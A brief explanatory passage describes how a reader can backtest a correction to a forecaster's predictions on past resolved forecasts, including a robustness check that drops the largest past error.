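Before using a correction, a reader can test it on the forecaster's past forecasts. For each resolved forecast from the third onward, the reader calculates the correction using only the errors known at the time, applies it, and checks whether the corrected forecast is closer to the outcome. The reader then repeats the test without the largest past error. If the correction doesn't reduce the average error both times, the reader shouldn't apply it to the next forecast.
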